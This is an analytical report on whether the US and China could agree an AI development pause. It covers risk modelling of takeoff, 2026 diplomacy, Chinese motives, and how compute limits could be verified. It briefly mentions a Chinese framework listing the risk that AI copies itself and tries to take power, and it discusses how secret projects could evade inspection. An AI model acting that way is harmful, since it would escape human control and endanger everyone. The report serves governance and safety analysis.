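The full model covers the takeoff period, from Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, compute doubles every six months, whether or not a country is pausing.

Gan represents danger as a monthly chance of catastrophe. Part of it comes from using models of a given capability, and part from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. If the monthly chances add up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75 percent for a single country at full speed, so H is about 1.39. A year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies all later danger by about 0.36, which would bring H down to 0.5 and the probability to 39 percent. A pause helps because safety research continues while capability stays fixed.

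With China racing too, the results are:

| Policy | Risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| US pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| US limits research to 5% of compute and spends 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
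| US spends 25% on safety without slowing research | 57% | 99% |
| US pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| US sets a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| US requires research to use older models | 87% | 97% |

The advantage of a treaty is that it allows a longer pause. In the first column, a 12-month pause by the United States alone does almost as well as one that China joins, and the difference of two percentage points is a poor reason to spend years negotiating. But in this model, a unilateral pause can't run beyond 12 months without letting China overtake the United States, while a mutual pause cuts the risk to 7 percent if it lasts two years and to 2.3 percent if it lasts three. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that the United States could gain at most "a year or so" by acting alone and possibly decades through an agreement.

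The unilateral pause does so well partly because it begins when American AI reaches the Automated Coder level and ends just as Chinese AI reaches it. Gan counts no danger from Chinese models below that level. If slightly weaker models are already dangerous, including China in the pause would bring a larger benefit.

The result also depends on what companies do during a pause. The risk falls to 29 percent if they shift their research compute to safety during a 12-month pause, but stays at 71 percent if they use all their compute to serve customers. Requiring companies to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, taken from serving customers instead of from research, lowers the risk to 57 percent. This wouldn't slow AI development, so Washington could adopt such a rule without giving up any of its lead.

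The United States could pause for longer if it slowed the spread of its advances to China. Halving the rate at which China absorbs them would allow a pause of about 15 months and reduce the risk to 18 percent. Reducing China's own research speed by a quarter would allow a pause of 13.5 months and leave the risk at 24 percent. This comparison favours better security at American companies over tighter chip controls, but Gan doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of either.

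### Rules that make things worse

Two of the domestic rules in the table raise the risk above that of a full-speed race. A monthly risk ceiling slows a company whenever its estimated danger reaches a set limit and shifts the spare compute to safety. An older-model rule requires companies to do their research with models that are some months old. If China didn't exist, the ceiling would cut the American risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the older-model rule would cut it to 68 percent. With China racing, the global risk rises to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the older-model rule.

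Both rules slow development mainly near the end of takeoff, when AI is most capable and the danger each month is highest. This gives China time to almost catch up, with very capable models but, by Gan's assumption, half as much safety learning. Under the risk ceiling, China's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole takeoff, so less of it falls in the most dangerous stage.

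Researchers at the AI Futures Project regard a risk ceiling as the best form of domestic regulation because it gains time when AI is both most dangerous and most useful for safety research. They argue that fixed compute limits gain most of their time too early. They also suggest a rule that would let companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Amodei's proposed waiting period is similar but much shorter, at 60 to 90 days.

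The two views differ mainly in their assumptions about China. A late slowdown makes sense if China is far behind, slows down too, or copies American safety methods, but it is dangerous if China keeps racing and is careless. The AI Futures Project would relax its ceiling if China sped up, whereas Gan's ceiling is fixed, so the 97 percent figure applies more to a rigid ceiling than to the group's proposal. But a government that planned to relax its ceiling would have to notice within months that China was catching up, and then allow more risk just when AI was most dangerous.

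### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and several of the most important, including the 75 percent risk and the value of safety research, come from the AI Futures Project's own guesses. Gan set the value of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the level the group thought a good domestic regime could achieve. The model can't confirm that a pause would work, because that assumption is built into it, but readers who accept the assumption can use the model to compare policies.

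A slower takeoff weakens the case for acting alone. When Gan doubles the length of the takeoff to 36 months, the risk under the best unilateral pause rises from 29 percent to 49 percent, and that pause should start about 15 months into the takeoff. The risk under a two-year mutual pause rises from 7 percent to 26 percent.

The choice between the table's two columns matters even more. In the first, the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes its takeoff. That might happen if the winner used its AI to protect everyone from the loser's, but Gan doesn't explain how. In the second, China completes its own takeoff regardless of what the United States has achieved, and the risk is 94 percent after the 12-month unilateral pause and 79 percent after the 24-month mutual one.

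Spreading safety knowledge would greatly reduce the risk in the second case. If China learned about safety as fast as the United States does at full speed, the risk after the unilateral pause would fall from 94 to 62 percent. If China kept its slower programme but adopted half of the American advances, the risk would fall to 47 percent. This supports Sheehan's proposal to share safety methods. Security rules meant to reduce diffusion should therefore leave safety research open, or they could do more harm than good.

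Gan leaves out war, so none of these percentages includes the chance that either government would attack the other's data centres to avoid losing. Gan also assumes that China's programme follows a fixed path. Beijing might instead respond to an American halt by spending far more to overtake, which would shorten the time available, or by slowing down too, which would lengthen it.

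## Would China sign, or follow?

China could help slow AI development in two ways. It could sign a negotiated pause, which would mean accepting a common limit, American inspectors in Chinese data centres and a public commitment by Xi. Or it could match rules the United States had already adopted, by giving orders to its own companies and calling the result Chinese policy. Plan A assumes that China signs, whereas Kokotajlo's later proposal requires China only to follow US rules, at least at first.

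The diplomacy of 2026 gives some evidence about signing, but less than three summits might suggest, because Washington never proposed a pause.

### Three summits and an alert channel

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalise it. US and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no second round followed. That November, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

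In July, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 started a dispute over how Chinese companies had caught up so fast, with talk of sanctions in Washington. The dispute was still going on when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Bessent announced that the AI dialogue was now in place and said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work.

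China's commerce ministry said that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials were therefore discussing AI and tariffs. That makes it easier to exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other, but a trade dispute could also stop the AI talks.

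The Washington summit of 25 September confirmed the dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese call it AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the SI dialogue is not specifically about AI that outperforms the best human experts. Neither text limits training. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the meeting produced "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

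Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. On 10 November, Bessent said that the summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

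Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ:

| Who described it | What the leaders agreed on AI |
|---|---|
| Trump, 20 November | To draw up safety rules together |
| Bessent, 20 November | That humans must be involved in major military decisions |
| Xinhua, China's state news agency | Nothing specific; Xi urged coordination on safety risks and human control |

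Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed to develop joint AI safety measures. On the day of the meeting, he had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he objects only to rules that bind everyone, but he gave no details of the joint measures. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) mentions neither agreement, but reports that the leaders will write an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", a phrase that covers the whole relationship.

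It is unclear whether the November round took place. The leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua described a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the round as due that month. If officials met, they have not published a result.

Beijing will talk about AI safety, but none of this shows whether it would accept a limit. When Xi asked Trump for safeguards in September and again in November, Trump had already publicly refused to slow down. Xi could look responsible at little risk, because he had no reason to expect Trump to say yes and ask for inspectors.

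### What China wants from AI

Beijing's main economic plan for AI is to use it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A pause that left existing models in use would interfere with this plan much less than with an attempt to build superintelligence. But the policy also calls for stronger models, and DeepSeek is openly trying to match human intelligence. Chinese officials who now care mostly about industry could change their minds if superintelligence began to look close.

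The Communist Party also wants to control what AI does. Under rules from 2023, generative AI offered to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and not incite people to overthrow the state. The party therefore has good reason to fear an AI that nobody can control. But its desire for control also makes a treaty harder, because Plan A would put American inspectors inside Chinese data centres and MIRI's draft would rely partly on whistleblowers.

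Chinese safety documents cover loss of control. A 2024 framework from a national standards committee lists the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take power from humans. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response. These documents are better evidence than summit speeches because Beijing wrote them for its own officials and companies, but none of them proposes a cap on training compute.

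Beijing proposes a larger role for developing countries in AI governance. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. MIRI's two-member council would fit badly with this message, because the two most advanced countries would decide what everyone else may train. But the council would also give China a veto and formal equality with the United States, which Xi might value more.

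The greatest obstacle to signing is probably China's suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to hold it back. Lim and Kok report that Beijing takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told them that China sees a "zero sum" American attitude as the main problem.

American officials have given the Chinese reasons to think so. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The day after the summit, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Amodei's plan also combined a slowdown with chip controls, and Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script. People in Washington can sincerely believe that both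 AI and China are dangerous, but a Chinese official can't easily tell them apart from people who use the danger of AI as an excuse.

### The quarrel over copying

On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies said this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

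The accusation affects both possible deals, however much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. If American officials believe that Beijing knowingly let its companies copy, they will doubt that it would enforce a training limit. Chinese officials can point out that a ban on distillation would protect American companies' sales as well as American security. It would also remove one of the few ways a country with fewer chips can keep up.

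Plan A would reduce the quarrel, because American companies would publish much of what Chinese companies now try to infer. Domestic-first regulation could make it worse. If Washington slowed its companies and tightened protection against copying at the same time, Chinese companies would lose some of what drives their progress before Beijing had agreed to anything. Chinese officials could then say that matching the American rules would help the United States protect its lead.

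The accusation didn't stop the two sides from holding talks twelve days later, on 20 September. Chen thinks later meetings might take up distillation once the two sides trust each other more. An earlier dispute over theft ended in an agreement. In 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions over Chinese hacking of American companies shortly before Xi was due in Washington. Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate, and the two presidents promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security researchers then saw fewer Chinese attacks on American companies, though some found that the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

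The 2015 case suggests that Beijing will sign under pressure if the text binds both sides equally and Beijing gives up little by accepting it. The case gives less reason to expect that the restraint will last.

### A tie, or a chance to catch up

A country that is behind has a good reason to accept an enforced tie. In the invented example used earlier (0 for a tie, +20 or −20 for finishing first or second, −100 if anyone loses control), China has a 20 percent chance of finishing first, so its expected score from racing is negative even if AI is perfectly safe. It should therefore want a treaty that actually stops both countries.

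If the United States restrains itself first and this raises China's chance of finishing first to q, China's expected score from carrying on is (1 − p)(40q − 20) − 100p, where p is the risk that the winner loses control. China prefers a tie when this score is negative, which happens when p is above (40q − 20)/(40q + 80).

| China's chance of finishing first if it carries on | Risk of losing control above which Beijing prefers a tie |
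|---|---|
| 20% | Any |
| 40% | Any |
| 60% | 4% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 100% | 17% |

In this example, China is most likely to accept a tie if the US slows down only a little. A complete US halt would give China the strongest reason to carry on, unless it thought AI was very dangerous. This agrees with Kokotajlo's account of Chinese motives.

Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own, and that they were probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders agree with him, a tie should appeal to them. But China is passing up the best chips it can legally buy, which suggests that its leaders care more about independence from American suppliers and perhaps expect to be stronger later. Easier access to chips may also be a weaker incentive than Washington assumes.

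The example probably overstates how much China wants to win. If Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its economy, finishing first might be worth only +5 to it, while an American victory would still be worth -20. Even if the United States halted completely, China would prefer a tie if it put the risk of losing control above about 5 percent, instead of the example's 17 percent.

Matching American rules would not necessarily produce a tie, however. If both countries limited research to 20 percent of their compute, and the United States had ten times as much compute to begin with, its researchers would still have ten times as much afterwards. China would have slowed down and still be behind. In the same example, suppose American restraint alone would give China an even chance of finishing first, with a 30 percent risk of losing control, and matching would restore the old odds of 80 to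 20 against China. Matching would then benefit China only if it cut the risk to about 20 percent or less. A common ceiling on the size of training runs would be more attractive to Beijing, because Chinese companies could reach it too.

China's record on nuclear weapons supports the distinction. In 2020 the first Trump administration publicly pressed China to join the arms talks between the United States and Russia. China had roughly 300 warheads and the United States several thousand. China would not sign a treaty that kept its arsenal smaller, and there was little prospect of one that made the two equal. Fu Cong, a senior Chinese diplomat, replied that China would happily join if the United States came down to its level. The United States didn't, and China had about 600 warheads by 2025.

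Nuclear testing is a closer parallel for China following American restraint. The United States carried out its last test in September 1992. China carried out seven more between October 1993 and July 1996, then announced a moratorium and, in September 1996, signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests. China did eventually follow, but it kept improving its weapons for nearly four years after the United States stopped testing. If China needs about a year to catch up in AI, a delay even a third as long would give it the lead. The parallel isn't exact, because nuclear tests did not risk producing a weapon that nobody controlled, and the United States already had an enormous, well-tested arsenal.

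Beijing could impose rules on its own companies. In 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online games a week, and it accepted large losses in the value of Chinese technology companies during a wider crackdown. A training limit would be a bigger step than China's existing rules on AI, but the Party would not need to win a vote in a divided legislature. It would be harder to convince Washington that Chinese companies were complying, since a domestic order would not provide for foreign inspectors.

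### An invitation and a demand

Beijing might respond differently to the same rules depending on whether Washington asks for them in public or in private. In 1994, the political scientist James Fearon wrote about "audience costs", the political damage leaders suffer at home when they make a threat in public and then back down. Leaders suffer similar damage when they give in to a foreign demand that everyone has heard. Xi does not face competitive elections, but he does have to consider other senior officials, the army, and a public that the Party has taught to resent foreign pressure. According to 杨 and 王, he told Trump that relations should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", a position that a visible retreat would contradict.

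Even a small political loss at home could change Beijing's decision. In the invented example, suppose American restraint would give China a 60 percent chance of finishing first and Beijing put the risk of losing control at 6 percent. Beijing would value carrying on at about −2.2 points and a tie at 0, so it would prefer the tie. If giving in to a public demand lost Xi 3 points at home, however, he would refuse. Washington could add a penalty, such as trade sanctions, but the penalty would have to take about 0.8 points from China just to undo the harm done by making the demand in public.

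An invitation would let Beijing announce a similar rule under a Chinese name, perhaps as part of its own safety framework, and claim to be leading. The United States would have to accept this. A president might be tempted to tell voters that he had made China stop, and could lose the agreement by saying so.

Public pressure can still help. A government can ignore a private invitation without embarrassment, and Chinese negotiators might never take up a quiet offer with no deadline. In 2015 the threat of sanctions was widely known, but the two countries negotiated in private and both made a promise. That combination seems more likely to work than a public ultimatum, though a single case can't show how Xi would respond over something as important as AI.

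Beijing might also refuse or withdraw because of Taiwan. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States must do the right thing on Taiwan to avoid a serious setback in relations. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to the island. It could just as easily suspend an AI dialogue, even one that was going well.

### Smaller steps in parallel

Some specialists are hopeful about what the two governments have already begun. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident channel does not require strategic trust, only that both countries admit they are vulnerable. With named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures, officials could establish the facts early in a crisis. For instance, if an AI developed in one country attacked computers in the other, the second government could quickly find out whether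 the first had ordered the attack.

Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that such a channel is feasible but doubts that the two countries would use it well. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Harjani also notes that the arrangement leaves out the private companies, which would usually learn of an incident first. He expects the arrangement to do little to reduce competition.

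Abiri, in the Caixin column, wants the dialogue to move on to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. Bessent already expected a modest version of this, in which the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If each government then required such tests at home, the result would be close to the parallel safety that Sheehan proposes, and neither would have to follow the other publicly.

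Pre-release testing seems the most likely form of Chinese cooperation over the next year. Beijing already tests models, the subject is on the agenda, and neither side would have to give up a lead or a chance of catching up. It would not amount to a pause, or even to matching a limit on research compute. Pre-release tests also leave out models that companies use only internally, where a takeoff would probably begin.

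Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the two leaders' goodwill. *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports that the current trade arrangement runs out on 10 January. If it lapses, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will have to deal with a trade dispute first.

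## Can compliance be checked?

In a negotiated pause, each government would want to know where the other's AI chips are, what those chips are computing, and whether the other's researchers have stopped the banned work. Inspectors can already count chips if a government lets them in. To tell what the chips are computing, they would need equipment that engineers are still developing. Nobody has a reliable way to find a small team testing a banned idea.

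*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by how much access they need. Satellites need none, inspectors need permission to enter a building, and some devices must be built into the hardware. More access generally gives better evidence, but it also exposes more secrets.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | What it exposes |
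|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Chips that left a factory and never reached a declared site | Usable now, with large gaps | Sales and customers |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now | Little that isn't already visible |
| Inspections | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | Could start at once | Exact locations and layouts |
| Monitoring devices | Banned training at a declared site | One to several years away | Possibly models, methods and customers' data |
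| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Usable now | Anything the person knows |

### Counting the chips

To count AI chips under Plan A, inspectors would trace existing ones through the sales records of the few companies that make them. Auditors at the factories would track new chips to licensed data centres that both countries could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips this way, according to Astral Codex Ten.

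Today's public records give only a rough idea of how many AI chips China has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. Inspectors who missed 1.5 percent of that total would miss the equivalent of 30,000 H100s, but the range of Epoch AI's estimate is more than 40 times as wide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total an unanswered question, so American negotiators would have no firm figure to check a Chinese declaration against.

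The two estimates can both be right. Epoch AI worked from indictments and press investigations, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes a signed deal with inspectors in both countries. Many smuggled chips are probably in large commercial data centres that inspectors could easily enter. But no government has tried to count chips this way, and by 2029 the missing 1.5 percent would be a much larger number of chips.

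Records of chip sales are improving for other reasons. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to show that those customers check their own customers. The rules came with its decision to allow some chip sales to China. The post compares Plan A's proposals to the rules for drugs such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections.

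Satellite images give a government evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's records. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes them as one independent check among several. They work best on the largest sites. A data centre with 30,000 H100s draws roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and analysts could easily mistake it for one. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep draw about as much power as one public car charger.

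Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. They expect better methods of spreading a training run across many sites, which would make each site smaller and harder to notice. At declared sites, inspectors could start immediately with simple methods such as counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, chips could report their own location by timing signals to servers in known places. This would show a foreign government only a chip's approximate location, but the chip would have to be very hard to tamper with.

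Phones and laptops are a smaller problem. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which even the Chinese government couldn't do secretly. That could change if production of consumer devices roughly doubled.

### What a hidden 1.5 percent could do

Kokotajlo's rule of thumb helps explain why the AI Futures Project expects a secret project of this size to need more than a decade. With 1.5 percent of the chips, researchers would work at about 12 percent of the speed they could reach with all of them. Gan's 18-month takeoff would last about 12 years if the project got no new chips or outside help.

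A hidden project could match existing models much sooner than it could surpass them. If it copied as efficiently as Chinese companies do now, it would take about 26 months to match the best American models after the US stopped advancing, according to Gan's simple catch-up formula. The whole Chinese programme would take 12 months, so even an imperfect count would more than double the time available.

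The danger from a secret project also depends on whether other AI development continues. Under Plan A, declared data centres would keep advancing with far more compute, so a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little. In a full halt, it might make its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient over a decade while declared projects made no progress. The AI Futures Project raised this objection when a reader proposed dismantling the chip industry. The reader replied that spies would probably find the project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years. If the reader is right about the chips, inspectors at chip factories could stop even an undetected project from replacing them, and it would gradually lose its compute.

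Plan A puts the chance of a covert Chinese project succeeding at less than 10 percent, since it would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could still gain by cheating, because signing the deal would slow American research even if the secret project failed. But China would have to slow nearly all its own research too. If Beijing thinks slowing both countries is in its interest, it already wants the deal, and a secret project would put the deal at risk.

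### Telling customer service from training

Counting a country's chips shows how much training it could do, but not how much it is doing. Plan A and MIRI's draft both let companies keep serving customers, so inspectors would have to determine whether the same chips are being used for inference or for training.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave each small group of chips, such as a group of 128. This would slow training, in which chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's parameters, but would barely affect text services such as chatbots, whose answers are only a few kilobytes. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. Inspectors would need to install and guard the equipment, but they wouldn't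 have to see any code. The limit would work less well against training methods that exchange less data, and it would interfere with services such as video.

Inspectors could also check samples of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices on the network cables that record what enters and leaves the chips. The operator gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, which would reveal any later change to it. The inspectors pick a few records at random, and a computer in a sealed room repeats the computations. If the approved model doesn't give the recorded answer to the recorded question, the chips were doing something else.

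Inspectors can limit their work by checking a random sample of records. If they check one in 1,000 and recognise every false record they see, an operator who falsifies 10,000 records has about a 0.005 percent chance of escaping detection. Checking only totals would take even less work, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that figures such as the share of compute used for training would not be enough to catch covert development. Domestic rules that limit research to a share of compute have the same weakness.

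To repeat a computation, an inspector needs the model, its code and often a customer's private conversation, and a dishonest inspector could steal all of these. The sealed room is meant to prevent this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, proposes a data centre, verified by both countries, that can run the checks without revealing the data. The newer designs try to avoid needing large computers that both sides trust, and leave only simple tasks, such as comparing two fingerprints, to highly secure devices. Operators might eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. These proofs currently take far too much computing power for routine use.

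Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment to take one to two years, while the Oxford report estimates a few years if governments make a serious effort. If large-scale work began in early 2027, governments could have working systems between 2028 and about 2030. Amodo, the hardware company behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is building a pilot that repeats computations from a single rack of Nvidia H200s, but a frontier data centre can have more than a thousand racks. Amodo also hopes to supply this equipment, so its optimism deserves some caution.

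Governments that needed an agreement sooner could give inspectors more access instead, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. They could also agree to a stricter rule that is easier to check, such as switching chips off, which inspectors can confirm with only a power meter.

### Finding banned research

Even a data centre that trains nothing can run AIs that do banned research. Companies could screen all requests for signs of such research, as many already do for other misuse, but users might disguise their requests. A foreign inspector would also need proof that the company was screening every request.

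People can do important research with very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so much of this work could continue on legal hardware. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so testing them properly takes more chips. Inspectors could also check the code of every large declared run for methods unknown before the ban, which would make it hard for a secret team to use its discoveries where most of the chips are.

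Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for a government to keep track of many of them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, with asylum for the informant's family. The agreement could also let inspectors interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview staff at chemical plants.

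Whistleblowers can take many years to come forward. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Disclosure that late would be useless in an AI agreement that left only a year to respond to a violation.

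Automation would make whistleblowers rarer. If each employee of a secret project had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 1,000 employees would have a 63 percent chance of being exposed that year. If AI did most of the work and the project had only 50 employees, the chance would fall to 5 percent. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem because a project with capable enough AI would need chips but hardly any human experts.

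A ban could greatly reduce frontier research even if it didn't catch every violator, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its level before the ban, but calls the figure speculative.

### When openness is itself a danger

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Each side has to reveal enough for the other to detect cheating, but not so much that the other could use the information to attack or overtake it. Sometimes no amount of openness meets both conditions, and the two countries keep arming even though both would be better off if they could trust each other to stop.

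Analysts cite Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when Saddam Hussein had to convince United Nations inspectors that he had no banned weapons, but the same inspections could show his enemies how weak he was and how he protected himself. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Long-range missiles were easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to check, because each could count the other's silos from space, and the count didn't help either of them find the other's submarines.

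Counting chips exposes relatively little, because companies announce their largest data centres and satellites can see them. Checking what the chips are doing would expose more, as in the Iraqi case. A stolen model could give the thief years of work in a single file, and inspectors might also learn which military agencies use a site and how to disable it. America would have more to lose, since its models are ahead. Beijing would show foreign officials how many chips it has and how well it uses them, information Washington could use to tighten its export controls.

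But the secrets may already be poorly protected. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) describes a 2025 report that circulated in the White House and found the new American data centres vulnerable to Chinese spying. If Chinese spies can already get in, inspectors would add less risk than they seem to. Better security would protect against spies and also make inspections much safer, because nobody could copy a model out of the building.

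Plan A deals with part of the conflict between inspection and secrecy by having companies publish their training methods, which leaves fewer secrets for inspectors to steal. The finished models and customers' conversations would still need protection. MIRI's draft keeps dangerous methods secret, so it depends more on inspectors who can check a laboratory's work without passing on what they learn.

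### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan models an agreement between two countries to find how much monitoring they would need and how much they would be willing to pay for. Each country values survival at 1 point and full control over the future at another 4. The two share control equally unless one successfully breaks out of the agreement. A country loses 0.8 points if it develops AI and 0.2 if it pauses.

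| What happens | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 each |
| One breaks out and the other keeps waiting | 80% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 for the cheat; 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 60% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, a country gets 3.2 by cheating and 2.5 by pausing. If the other cheats, it gets 1.0 by cheating too and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore cheat and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

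Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat if the other country discovers the cheating in time to restart its own programme. The cheating country then gets only 1.0, the payoff from a race, instead of 3.2. If q is the chance of discovery in time, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from complying once q reaches 32 percent.

Gan assumes that inspectors discover breakouts at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one discovery in a response window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 percent, mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so inspectors would need to discover a breakout in an average of 31 months or less.

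The gain from cooperating limits how much monitoring each country will accept. Pausing together is worth 1.5 points more than racing, and Gan sets the loss from monitoring at 27m points for each country, where m is the monitoring rate. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056, at which cheating takes an average of 18 months to detect. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the response window is at least 0.383/m, or 6.89 months.

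A 32 percent chance of discovery would reassure few governments. It makes cheating worse on average than complying for a country with exactly these values, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The two countries would need six times as much monitoring to have a 90 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. That monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2 points, more than three times what each gains from the agreement.

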